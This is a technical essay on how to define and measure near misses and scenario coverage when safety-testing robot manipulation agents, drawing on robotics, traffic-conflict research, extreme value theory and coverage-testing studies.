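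Now suppose a gripper closes on a sponge with a force of 5 N. Distance and time to contact both fall to zero, although nothing is wrong. The table compares the two cases and gives the main reason each measure disagrees with the others.

| Measure | Coffee near the hand | Gripper on the sponge | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | No | Yes | Harm: every contact counts, and a narrow escape does not |
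| Time to contact, threshold 1.0 s | 0.3 s, a near miss | 0 s, a near miss | Harm for the sponge, threshold for the coffee |
| Required braking, limit 1 m/s² | 0.83 m/s², within the limit | Rises without bound as the gap closes | Prediction: the hand stays still |
| Protective separation distance | 0.775 m too close | Does not apply | Prediction: the hand approaches at 1.6 m/s |
| Contact force, limit 200 N | 200 N to spare | 195 N to spare | Harm: a scald needs no force |
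| Tilt, limit 15° | 2° to spare | Does not apply | Threshold: how small a margin counts as near |
| Whether harm is still avoidable | Yes, if the hand stays still | Yes | Prediction: what the hand and the robot can do |

### Harm, prediction and threshold

The disagreement over the sponge is the easiest to resolve, because a tester can declare in advance which contacts the task requires. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that checks a robot's next motion for danger. The paper's rules for scoring a policy's rollouts count contact as an intended grasp if both finger pads touch the target object while the gripper is closing. Most other contacts count as hazards if their impulse exceeds 0.005 N·s in one simulation step, which is an average force of 1.25 N over 4 ms.

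By these rules, the coffee episode is safe, since moving close to an object or person is not a hazard. Shan and colleagues make one exception, counting a sharp object within 5 cm of an animal as a hazard even without contact. But a knife near a person's hand is a hazard only if it touches the hand. A robot could therefore pass after stopping a knife 1 cm from a finger but fail after stopping it 4 cm from a dog. This is probably an oversight, but it shows how easily a list of rules can classify similar near misses differently.

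Differences in predicted motion are harder to settle. If the child's hand stays still, the robot has 2.5 cm to spare. If the hand drifts towards the mug at just over 5 cm/s, it reaches the mug before the robot has stopped. The protective separation distance assumes a much faster approach. At an adult's walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot would need 0.925 m even with no response time and no allowances for measurement errors. *TRACE* (2026), a study of a robot that follows a person, divides the distance between them by the absolute value of a speed, so a robot backing away at 0.5 m/s gets the same "time to human" as one advancing at that speed.

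The choice of prediction matters in traffic too. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) took recorded moments when one car was following another and calculated what would happen if the front car braked. A crash would have followed in 14.4% of the moments that were safe by a time-to-collision threshold of 1.25 s. In about half of all the moments, the time to collision was infinite because the rear car was no faster than the front one, but 7.6% of these would still have ended in a crash.

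Thresholds are the most arbitrary part. Even for cars, *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on which times to collision are dangerous, except at very low values. With the 1.0 s threshold from driving, this robot would have a near miss whenever it moved at 0.5 m/s towards something less than half a meter away, which happens most of the time in a kitchen. A threshold based on braking makes more sense. Braking from 0.5 m/s at 1 m/s², the robot stops in 0.5 s and travels 0.125 m, which it would cover in 0.25 s without braking. It therefore needs a time to contact of at least 0.25 s to avoid a still hand. At 0.3 s, it had 0.05 s to spare.

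The tilt limit has a similar weakness because the angle at which coffee spills depends on how full the mug is. In a straight-sided mug 8 cm across, coffee at rest spills at about 14° if its surface is 1 cm below the rim and at about 27° if it is 2 cm below. A tilt of 13° is therefore a near miss in the first mug but not in the second. Braking adds to the effect of tilt, so a tester who checks each margin separately can miss a spill. A steady deceleration of 1 m/s² slopes the surface by about another 6°. If the first mug leaned forward by 13° while the robot braked at that rate, the coffee would spill even though the robot had kept to both limits.

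### Drops and collisions in SafeCasa

All the measures above need exact positions or forces. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had people judge safety from videos of simulated kitchen tasks. They began with 100 rollouts of the VLA GR00T N1.5 and found that most unsafe events were drops or collisions. They divided drops into early releases and unstable grasps. In a collision, the robot either hit an obstacle in its path or knocked its gripper into the object it was trying to pick up.

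The main dataset has 1,115 trajectories, 975 for training and 140 for testing. The researchers made many of the unsafe ones by altering human demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper early or placing an obstacle in the robot's way. The frequency of harm in this dataset therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a policy causes harm.

To get a more natural sample, Kim and colleagues ran GR00T 600 more times on six pick-and-place tasks. They set aside 80 episodes that were ambiguous or did not fit the labels, leaving 520.

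| Task outcome | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 358 | 41 |
| Failure | 79 | 42 |

About one in ten successful episodes was unsafe, and about two in three failed episodes were safe. The 80 excluded episodes are especially relevant to near misses because some involved very light contacts or falls from just above a surface. Others contained several unsafe events or had a doubtful success label. Of the remaining 520 episodes, 16% were unsafe. Over all 600, the share ranges from 14% if every excluded episode is counted as safe to 27% if every one is counted as unsafe. The two annotators labeled different tasks, so their agreement cannot be measured.

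Kim and colleagues then tested whether vision-language models could make the same judgments. They used all 83 unsafe rollouts and 166 of the safe ones, so always answering "safe" would be right 66.7% of the time. The best model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on SafeCasa, was right 74.7% of the time. Its published scores imply that it caught 42 of the 83 unsafe rollouts and wrongly flagged 22 of the safe ones. This result may overstate how well the model would work as a monitor on a robot, because the researchers chose video frames from unsafe rollouts around the known start of the unsafe event, which a monitor would not have.

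SafeCasa has no label for a close call. If an obstacle stands in the way and the robot gets past it, the rollout is a safe success, whether the clearance was 20 cm or 2 mm. The coffee episode would also be a safe success if the robot then delivered the mug.

### Harmless failures, minor harms and lucky successes

A near miss can belong to any of the four groups in the table, so a tester cannot find near misses by looking only at failures. If the robot with the coffee gives up after stopping, the episode becomes a safe failure, but the child was just as close to being scalded. A robot that fails to pick up the sponge before time runs out is also a safe failure, but nobody came close to harm.

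A minor harm differs from a near miss in that something bad has happened, but one event can be both. If the robot spills a little coffee on the counter beside the child's hand, the spill is a minor harm, and it is also a near miss because the coffee almost scalded the child. The H1 likewise damaged equipment and narrowly missed people. A tester therefore has to say which harm the robot nearly caused.

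A success is lucky if the robot did not control it. In an example from SafeCasa, the robot lets go of a pear before reaching a stable position, but the pear still ends up where it should. Kim and colleagues label this unsafe. The label seems severe for a pear, but a robot that did the same with a wine glass might break it. HSE's guide to accident investigation says that it is often "pure luck" whether an undesired circumstance turns into a near miss or an accident, and recommends basing the depth of investigation on the potential consequences and the chance of a repeat.

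### A working definition in four parts

These distinctions suggest a definition for robots. To call an event a near miss, a tester would have to state the harm the robot avoided, the margin by which it did so, a plausible change that would have caused the harm, and how severe the harm would have been. This combination is an inference from the sources, none of which proposes it for manipulation. The table applies it to three of the cases.

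| Part | Coffee and the child's hand | H1 and the crane | Pear released early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Scald | Crane or robot strikes a technician | Pear falls on the floor |
| Margin | 2.5 cm after braking at 1 m/s² | Unknown | Distance from the landing point to the edge of the counter |
| Change | Braking more than 0.05 s later | Technician stands closer | Release a moment sooner |
| Severity | Minor to major injury | Possibly fatal | Damage only |

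The sponge case is not a near miss by HSE's definition because there is no identifiable harm that it could have caused. The H1 case is a near miss, but Ngo's report does not give the distance between the crane and the technicians, so a tester has no margin to compare with those of other events.

Aviation investigators already judge events partly by the accidents they could have become. Under the event risk classification that ICAO (2024), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes, an analyst asks how severe the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated, and then judges how effective the remaining safety barriers were. Under the EU regulation reproduced in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, analysts also begin by identifying the most likely type of accident that the event could have become, and then how many people it could have killed.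 In traffic research, *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) criticizes the usual measures because they are based on the assumption that closer vehicles are more likely to crash, with no account of what would have to happen for a near-crash to become a crash.

The change is also the weakest part of the definition, since almost any event becomes a near miss if the imagined change is large enough. For example, a child across the room might have run into the robot. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes the related point that simulated collisions can show what could have happened but not exactly what would have happened. A tester can limit the problem by fixing a range of changes before seeing any results. In simulation, the tester can then rerun the saved state with those changes. If braking begins up to 0.1 s late, with every delay equally likely,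 half of the coffee reruns end in contact. With delays of up to 0.5 s, 90% do. Two testers can compare these figures only if they used the same range.

Rating severity also takes judgment. HSE separates minor from serious injuries by the number of days someone is unfit for work, which doesn't work for a child. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots, grades safety violations as critical, dangerous or risky. Its examples of critical hazards are tools such as knives and welding torches, so it is unclear how to grade a mug of hot coffee. ICAO accepts that judging barriers is also partly subjective, but expects analysts to become more consistent as they learn which barriers are typical.

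A simpler definition would be better than the four-part one if it led testers to nearly the same scenarios, because it would take less work to apply. For example, a tester could compare time to contact with the robot's stopping time and use a list of intended contacts. That definition would probably work for an arm that only moves boxes near people, but it would miss the tilted mug and the early release.

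Poor agreement between annotators would also count against the four-part definition. Shan and colleagues had two people label 300 random clips without seeing the automatic labels, and the two sets of labels, human and automatic, matched 95.7% of the time. The rules had left 6.8% of all clips undecided, mostly light touches and slow slips. An AI agent reviewed these, and its labels matched those of two annotators 88% of the time in a sample of 100. If annotators who had to name a plausible change agreed much less often than this, fixed rules would be more useful, even with their odd exceptions.

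Testers could also use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no category. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) gives each driven path a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a car gets closer to an unsafe situation or stays near one for longer. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but an engineer cannot tell from a score of 0.7 whether to move the child, slow the robot or fill the mug less.

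## Whether near misses predict harm

Testers count near misses to learn about injuries and damage. If policies with more near misses also cause more harm, testers can use the count to rank policies. To estimate how much harm a policy will cause, they also need to know how many near misses occur per injury. Traffic researchers have studied both uses, and the evidence is stronger for ranking than for estimating a rate of harm.

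### Hard braking and crash records

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking with crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from Google's Android Auto for September 2025, and the crash data came from ten years of police reports. Segments with a hard-braking event outnumbered those with a reported crash by 18 to 1. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways.

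After adjusting for road type, lanes, ramps and curves, the researchers found significantly more crashes where drivers braked hard more often. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice the rate of hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. With 100,000 segments, an effect as small as California's can be statistically significant but would be of little help in choosing which roads to repair.

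The number of hard-braking events per crash also depends on the road. Published averages give about 4,000 events per crash on California's local roads and about 600 on its controlled-access highways. An analyst who applied the local ratio to the highways would underestimate the number of highway crashes almost sevenfold. For robots, the ratio of near misses to harmful events might differ just as much between tasks such as pouring coffee and stacking plates.

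Li and colleagues also cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. The braking study tests only the correlation, and only across locations. It does not show whether a particular driver who braked hard had nearly crashed.

### Extending near misses to the crash boundary

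Extreme value theory estimates the risk of crashes from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio between the two. In traffic, an analyst fits a curve to the closest calls and extends it to the point where a crash would occur. Hydrologists and meteorologists also use the theory to estimate events more extreme than any on record.

The analyst first divides the observations into blocks, such as one hour at an intersection, and keeps the shortest post-encroachment time from each. The usual formula describes maxima, so the analyst puts a minus sign in front of each time. A value of −0.5 s is then larger, and more dangerous, than −2 s, and a crash corresponds to zero or above. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values from long blocks approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

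G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

G(x) is the probability that the largest value in a block is at most x. The location μ sets where the distribution lies, the scale σ sets how wide it is, and the shape ξ sets how quickly its tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. When ξ is negative, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ. The chance of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0).

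Suppose μ is −1.5 s and σ is 0.4 s, so (0 − μ)/σ is 3.75. With a shape of −0.2, the bracket is 1 − 0.2 × 3.75, or 0.25. Raising that to the fifth power gives about 0.001, so the chance of a crash is about 0.1% per block.

| Shape ξ | Blocks with a post-encroachment time below 1 s | Blocks with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.3% |
| −0.1 | 23% | 0.9% |
| −0.2 | 21% | 0.1% |
| −0.3 | 19% | 0% |

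In 100 hours of observation, the analyst would expect between 19 and 25 blocks with a post-encroachment time below 1 s, depending on which shape is right. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. But over 1,000 hours, the four curves predict about 23, 9, 1 and no crashes. With a shape of −0.3, the post-encroachment time cannot fall below 0.17 s, so a crash is impossible under that model. The near misses that are common enough to count therefore provide little evidence about which prediction is right.

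### Checks against collisions

The most direct check is a driving-simulator study, *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018), which recorded 100 drivers overtaking on two-lane roads. The drivers completed 1,287 passes and also had nine head-on and two rear-end collisions. The researchers fitted the distribution to the 463 collision-free passes that ended with a time to collision below 1.5 s with the oncoming car. The model estimated that 1.95% of such close passes would end in a head-on collision, and the observed share was 9 out of 472, or 1.91%.

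This agreement is encouraging but less precise than it looks. With nine collisions, the 95% interval for the observed share is 0.7% to 3.1%. The published interval for the estimate, 1.92% to 1.98%, is far too narrow to reflect uncertainty about the shape parameter, which the researchers estimated at −0.217 with a standard error of 0.041. Changing that parameter by two standard errors in either direction, with the other parameters at their average values, moves the estimate to between about 0.3% and 3.3%. For rear-end collisions, the model predicted 0.33% against an observed 0.40%, but Cavadas and colleagues had chosen a transformation of the data partly because it predicted better.

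On real roads, matching near misses to crashes is harder. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used recordings from automated vehicles at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They projected each car's outline up to 3 s ahead and noted when it would touch another car or a curb. The locations in local crash records were too imprecise to match to these encounters, so the researchers instead tested how well their model identified severe near misses in held-out data. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.75 to 0.89.

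These scores do not show that the model predicts crashes, and they may overstate how well it predicts near misses. Its inputs include the distance and relative speed at the most dangerous moment, which are enough to roughly calculate the time to collision it has to predict. The model also predicted too many near misses at the most severe thresholds, which are the closest to a crash.

The Miami study also illustrates the problem with the shape parameter, which Anis and colleagues call notoriously difficult to estimate. Their two models of the same encounters between cars at intersections gave values of −0.31 and −0.68. Judging by the published coefficients, the first model's curve ends almost exactly at contact in an average encounter, while the second model's curve ends 1.1 s before contact. The second model therefore allows a crash only when conditions are worse than average, such as when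 the cars are closing unusually fast.

All three researchers also contributed to *Simulating the Unseen*, a more skeptical position paper from 2025. It argues that times to collision between about 1.0 and 2.5 s can rank situations by severity but cannot give their absolute risk, since many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. It also objects that extreme value theory depends on hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail. The worked example and the two Miami estimates support that objection. The simulator study shows that the method can still produce close estimates when conditions are controlled and collisions are recorded.

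Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, review 56 sources and conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. They cite a finding that the short formula for time to collision can differ by roughly 20% from a calculation that includes the cars' shapes and turning, even when the time is below 1.5 s. An error of that size moves many events into or out of the tail to which the curve is fitted.

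In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (December 2025), Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues applied criticality metrics to 159 simulated scenarios that all end in a collision, and checked whether each metric flagged the other vehicle as dangerous. Time to collision flagged it at least once in 97.7% of the scenarios, but in only 17% of individual frames with a threshold of 1 s and 35% with a threshold of 4 s. Such accident data can mislead, because some of the unflagged frames may come from before the danger began. The low shares are therefore not clearly a fault in the metric.

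Every scenario ends in a crash, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Time to accident, one of the best-performing metrics, flagged the other vehicle in 97.6% of frames. Gamerdinger and colleagues' formula for it includes speeds but not distance, so its high score may have little to do with how close the cars were. A tester who tried near-miss metrics only on rollouts in which a robot broke something couldn't measure false alarms either.

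### A different boundary for robots

For cars, the analyst extends the curve to the moment of contact. Manipulation requires contact, so the analyst instead needs to extend the curve of a quantity such as tilt or force to the value at which harm occurs, for example when a drink spills or a glass breaks.

Such limits vary from one object to the next. The coffee in the earlier example spilled at about 14° or 27°, depending on whether it stood 1 cm or 2 cm below the rim. Suppose a robot's largest tilt per trip follows the distribution above with a location of 8°, a scale of 1.5° and a shape of 0. The chance of a spill is then about 1.8% per trip with the fuller mug and about three in a million with the less full one, so a 1 cm difference in coffee level changes the estimate more than five thousandfold even though the robot moves in the same way.

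The near misses and the harm should also have similar causes. A thousand slightly firm grips show how much the gripper's force varies, but they don't show how likely the arm is to drive a glass into a shelf because a camera misjudged the shelf's position. A curve fitted to the grips would leave out that kind of accident. Researchers could fit a separate curve for each cause, such as slipping, tilting and misjudged positions, but would need enough near misses of each kind.

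### Injuries and hours of use

Road safety researchers can compare their estimates with police reports and miles driven. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, police reports miss 30 to 40% of crashes that are minor or injure nobody. The reports are still good enough for some comparisons. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Calculating that difference requires a count of injuries, a measure of use and a human baseline.

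No comparable injury rate appears to have been published for household manipulation agents. Incident databases such as the OECD's collect individual events, but three incidents could mean a very dangerous product or a very common one, depending on how many robots were at work and for how long. It is also unclear what unit of exposure should replace the mile. A robot that hands over sixty cups an hour has far more opportunities to scald someone than one that hands over one, so a rate per handover would be fairer than a rate per hour. For a robot that might fall over, a rate per hour upright would make more sense.

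Consumer injury data can fill part of the gap. The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), run by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, collects records of emergency department visits from a sample of hospitals, including the product involved and the injury. Testers could use these records to choose hazards and estimate severity by checking which household objects injure people, which parts of the body they injure, and how often patients have to stay in hospital.

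Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used the database in roughly this way in *EMBGUARD*, drawing on it and on the World Health Organization's classification of diseases to define seven types of risk for robots, such as fire, cuts and crushing. They then built 15,100 image-action pairs to train a model that checks a robot's next action for danger. About half of the pairs are risky because the researchers wanted a balanced training set, so the proportion doesn't show how often a robot encounters danger in a kitchen.

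NEISS cannot supply a rate for robots. It omits near misses, broken plates and burns treated at home, and it does not record how many hours people spend cooking. A time-use survey could provide those hours and give a rough human baseline, but people and robots make different mistakes. Many kitchen cuts happen because the person holding the knife also holds the food. A robot would not injure itself this way, but it may endanger someone who would otherwise have been in another room.

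### Realism of simulated scenarios

Because injury data is so scarce, testers will rely on simulation. A near miss in a simulator can predict real harm only if the scenario and the physics are realistic. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi measured the realism of scenarios for automated driving. They compared 1,049 simulated collisions from the DeepScenario collection with 282 real collisions in self-driving mode that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

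| Feature | Real collisions | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5% | 49% |
| Daylight | 63% | 50% |
| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

Song and colleagues also measured how much each simulated collision differed from the real ones on five features, including weather and collision type. By this measure, the simulated collisions resembled real ones. The collection therefore contained plausible collisions in unrealistic proportions, which importance weights can correct if the real frequencies are known. But none of the five features describes speed or distance, so the comparison does not show whether the cars moved realistically. DeepScenario's lead author told the researchers that the simulator sometimes threw a car into the air after a collision.

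Even the real collision frequencies are hard to interpret. It rained on 18.6% of days in San Francisco in 2023, but only 5% of the real collisions happened in rain. Automated cars may be safer in the rain, or companies may test them less in bad weather. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on the hours driven in each kind of weather.

Robot testers have no collection of real accident records for such a comparison, and simulated contact adds errors of its own. Failures found in simulation can recur on real arms, as with the deformed USB plugs, but the violation rates Peng and colleagues measured in simulation did not predict the real rates. One source of error is that averaging force over a time step can hide brief peaks. For example, if a force rises smoothly to 400 N and falls back to zero within 2 ms, its average over a 5 ms step is about 100 N. A simulator that reports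 this average would show the force as well below a 200 N limit that it actually exceeded.

Simulators also often soften contacts to keep the calculation stable, which lowers the peak force. In the spring model used earlier for collisions with a hand, peak force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a simulated contact with a quarter of the real stiffness produces half the peak force. Simulated friction may also be too high, which could explain why Fan and colleagues saw slips only on the real arm. These errors distort the most extreme values, from which an extreme value model extrapolates.

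### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could begin by studying harm that costs little and injures nobody. Robots running perhaps 20 different policies would carry drinks, stack glasses and pass objects to dummy hands fitted with force sensors. The researchers would fix the near-miss measures and thresholds in advance, draw the starting conditions from stated frequencies instead of choosing likely failures, and record every spill, breakage and instance of excessive force.

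If about 1% of rollouts caused harm, 10,000 rollouts per policy would produce about 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At a minute each, the 200,000 rollouts for 20 policies would take 20 robot arms about a week of continuous running, plus time to clean up and reset the scenes.

The researchers would fit their models to the harmless rollouts from half of the tasks, excluding the harmful ones much as Cavadas and colleagues excluded collisions, and then predict the harm in the other half. Near misses would be useful for ranking policies if they ranked them by actual harm more accurately than a count of failed tasks did. They would be useful for estimating risk only if the predicted rates of harm also matched the observed rates in the second half. If the number of near misses per breakage varied between tasks as much as hard braking per crash varies between roads,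 testers could still compare policies on the same task but could not convert a count of near misses into a rate of harm.

Testing whether near misses predict injuries to people would require a second study, in real homes. Manufacturers would have to log hours, handovers and near misses, and regularly ask households about injuries, since many people would not report a bruise unless asked. If robots injured someone once in every 100,000 hours, collecting 100 injuries would take 10 million hours, or nearly 14 years for 1,000 robots that each work two hours a day. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in about 16 months, so manufacturers would probably have to pool their records, or start with minor injuries that happen more often.

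## Whether manipulation scenarios can be covered

A tester who counts near misses learns nothing about untested situations. Coverage is meant to measure how much the tests left out, but its meaning depends on which set the tester wants to cover. A tester who reports full coverage for a manipulation agent could be making any of at least five claims.

| Set to cover | What full coverage means | Claim it supports in a safety case | What can still go wrong |
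|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The tests include every listed value or combination | The tests skipped none of the listed conditions | The list lacks a value or a whole factor |
| Situations | Every cell in a grid of situations contains a test | The robot has faced every listed kind of situation | Two situations in one cell cause different failures |
| Hazards | Every listed hazard has at least one test | The developer has examined every known hazard | Nobody thought of the hazard |
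| Robot behavior | Every cell in a grid of outcomes contains a scenario | The developer has looked for many kinds of failure | The failures may be common or very rare |
| Real use | Scenarios occur in the tests as often as in use | The failure rate is below a stated limit | Use changes, or a rare failure is very severe |

A safety case may need several of these claims at once. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) divide the coverage argument into two levels. For each component requirement, the developer has to show that the tests covered the scenarios relevant to it. For the requirements as a whole, the developer has to argue that the tests covered the ODD, including unsafe scenarios that nobody had thought of.

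The second level follows ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. To look for unknown dangers, Hodge and colleagues have one language model propose obstacle layouts for a simulated mobile robot and another criticize them. If a layout causes many crashes, the first model produces similar layouts; otherwise it tries something new. Each failure found becomes a known danger, but nobody can count the unknown ones that remain. Hodge and colleagues' example requirement is zero collisions, which no finite number of passed tests can establish. Koopman's warning that testing alone does not make a system safe therefore also applies to coverage.

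### Combinations, pairs and failure rates

A kitchen test that varies ten factors, such as weight, friction, lighting and the wording of the instruction, at five levels each has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per rollout, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to run each once.

Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests. Every level of each factor must occur at least once with every level of every other factor. Two factors with five levels each have 25 pairs of levels, and a single test can include only one of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests. With 25 tests, the tester can cover all the pairs for at most six such factors, so ten factors require somewhat more, but a few dozen are enough.

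These 25 tests will include any dangerous combination of two conditions, such as a heavy pan and a wet handle. They can miss a danger that arises only when a child is also standing nearby, because three factors with five levels each have 125 combinations, and 25 tests include at most a fifth of them.

Neither kind of coverage gives a failure rate. To estimate one, the tester has to draw scenarios at random, with each as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in real use. If 1,000 independent tests of this kind produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles driven. These tests cover at most 0.01% of the combinations, but the bound doesn't depend on how many combinations there are.

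A hand-picked set of tests gives no such bound, however large the set is. A robot could pass 1,000 tests with dry objects and still drop every wet one. Importance sampling can correct for a deliberate choice of tests, but only if the tester knows how often each scenario occurs in real use and in the tests.

Even a valid bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is weak for a household robot. At that rate, a robot that does 50 tasks a day would fail about once a week. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

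### Counting scenarios with RoboVAST

The most direct way to measure coverage is to count scenarios. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, use the formula

coverage = (concrete scenarios tested / valid concrete scenarios) × 100%.

RoboVAST is open-source software that generates scenarios for robots and runs them in parallel. The user lists values for the robot's settings, its surroundings and its task. Constraints then remove invalid combinations, such as those with a goal the robot cannot reach. The user also has to divide continuous quantities into a finite number of values, since otherwise the denominator would be infinite.

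The percentage depends heavily on that division. If the kitchen tester used ten levels for each factor instead of five, there would be 1,024 times as many combinations, and the coverage of the same tests would be divided by 1,024. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same list of values.

Pasch and colleagues demonstrated the software on a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in five indoor maps. They generated 5,480 concrete scenarios and ran each one 20 times. The repetitions do not raise coverage, but they make intermittent failures much easier to find. A robot that fails a scenario 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only about a 1% chance of passing all 20.

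Repeating a scenario helps more with some kinds of failure than others. In the tests of safe distance from obstacles, 94% of the failed runs came from scenarios that the robot failed all 20 times. In the tests with degraded sensors, only 33% did, so a tester who ran each scenario once would have missed many weaknesses. A VLA that chooses its motions partly at random needs repeated runs for the same reason. Pasch and colleagues have tested only navigation so far and name manipulation and pairwise testing as future work.

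### Different failures in the same cell

Testers can shorten the list of situations by grouping similar ones into cells and testing each cell. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) define a situation as a starting state and rules for how it may develop, so that other actors can react to the vehicle. They contrast situation coverage with coverage of a program's code or written requirements. If the developers never considered overtaking an extra-wide vehicle, neither the code nor the requirements will address it, so tests can cover both completely and still miss that situation.

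The grid has three dimensions, each a distance on the map, such as the distance from the car's start to its target. Dividing each distance into six levels gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. A program generated 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that filled an empty cell. The program filled about 80% of the cells, while random testing filled 36% in the same computing time.

Hawkins and Alexander also planted seven faults in the car's software. Both methods found all seven. The coverage-guided method found an average of 5.05 faults per map, and random testing found 4.50. This small difference is only weak evidence against situation coverage, because Hawkins and Alexander had chosen faults that were easy to trigger. The software was also so immature that about a third of the runs had an accident without any planted fault. They expect the method to help more with mature software, whose remaining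 faults are harder to find.

Any such grid assumes that all situations in a cell reveal the same faults. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* that this assumption can fail. They tested the software of a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. Two angles and a depth describe each starting position. They discarded positions the robot could not reach and divided the rest into 5,075 cells, each about 0.8° wide in both angles and spanning a seventh of the available depth.

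They classified failures by the regions the needle tip passed through up to its first violation. For example, the tip might go straight from inside the eye into forbidden tissue, or leave safely through the port and then touch the tissue from outside. They found seven such patterns.

| Method | Tests | Cells covered | Tests that failed | Failure patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test in every cell | 5,075 | 100% | 9.0% | 3 of 7 |
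| Random testing | 4 × 4,603 | 52% on average | 3.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Genetic search, which alters risky inputs | 4 × 4,603 | 12% on average | 89.5% | 7 of 7 |

The grid method reached full coverage but missed four patterns because it tried only one starting position per cell, and two positions in the same cell can fail in different ways. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of random testing, which used more than three times as many tests. A random selection of 5,075 of those tests would contain about four patterns on average, only one more than the grid method found. Even so, a tester who stopped at 100% coverage would not have known the other patterns existed.

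The failure rates also show why a tester needs to know how often different situations occur in real use. The same software failed 3.4%, 9.0% or 89.5% of its tests depending on how the researchers chose them, and none of these figures is an estimate of its failure rate in surgery. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 4,603 tests because that many independent passes would give 99% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%. That bound would apply only to the distribution from which they drew the tests, and the software failed some of them anyway.

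They suggest extending the method to vision-language-action models (VLAs), but note that geometry alone would not be enough. For example, a grid of positions would put a request for a spoon and a request for a knife in the same cell. The tests would also have to vary the scene's appearance, the wording of the instruction and what happened earlier.

### Filling a grid with failures

Quality-diversity search combines coverage with a search for failures. It divides measured features of a rollout into a grid and tries to find the worst scenario for each cell. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) applied it to shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses the person's goal and helps reach it. In most of their experiments, the arm had to reach one of two bottles.

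One of the grids had 25 levels for the distance between the bottles and 100 for how far the simulated person's steering strayed from a straight path. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, began with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picked a stored scenario, changed it slightly and simulated the result. It stored the new scenario if its grid cell was empty or if the robot took longer than in the scenario already there. Each simulation ended after 10 seconds if the robot had not reached the correct bottle.

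After 10,000 simulated scenarios, MAP-Elites filled 63% of this grid, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for an optimizer that searched only for the worst scenarios. On a grid that replaced the steering error with an estimate of how rationally the person steered, MAP-Elites filled 63%, random sampling 22% and the optimizer 25%.

Random sampling covers such grids poorly because it rarely produces extreme values. In the experiment, the simulated path had five intermediate points, each shifted sideways by up to 5 cm. The total error was the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A total below 1 cm requires every shift to be small, so random shifts produce one only about once in 19,000 tries. Ten thousand random scenarios would therefore probably include at most one or two people who steered almost perfectly.

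The most surprising failure occurred with such a person when one bottle stood behind the other. The robot approached the nearer bottle on its way to the farther one and got stuck there. As it came close, its software overestimated the probability that the person wanted the nearer bottle, and the robot's own motion canceled out the person's weak joystick input. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing harder. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failures were not just products of the simulator.

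The robot may still fail in a cell where the search found no failures. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to predict outcomes and guide the search. MAP-Elites had found no failures in scenarios where the person steered almost perfectly and the bottles were far apart, but their method found some.

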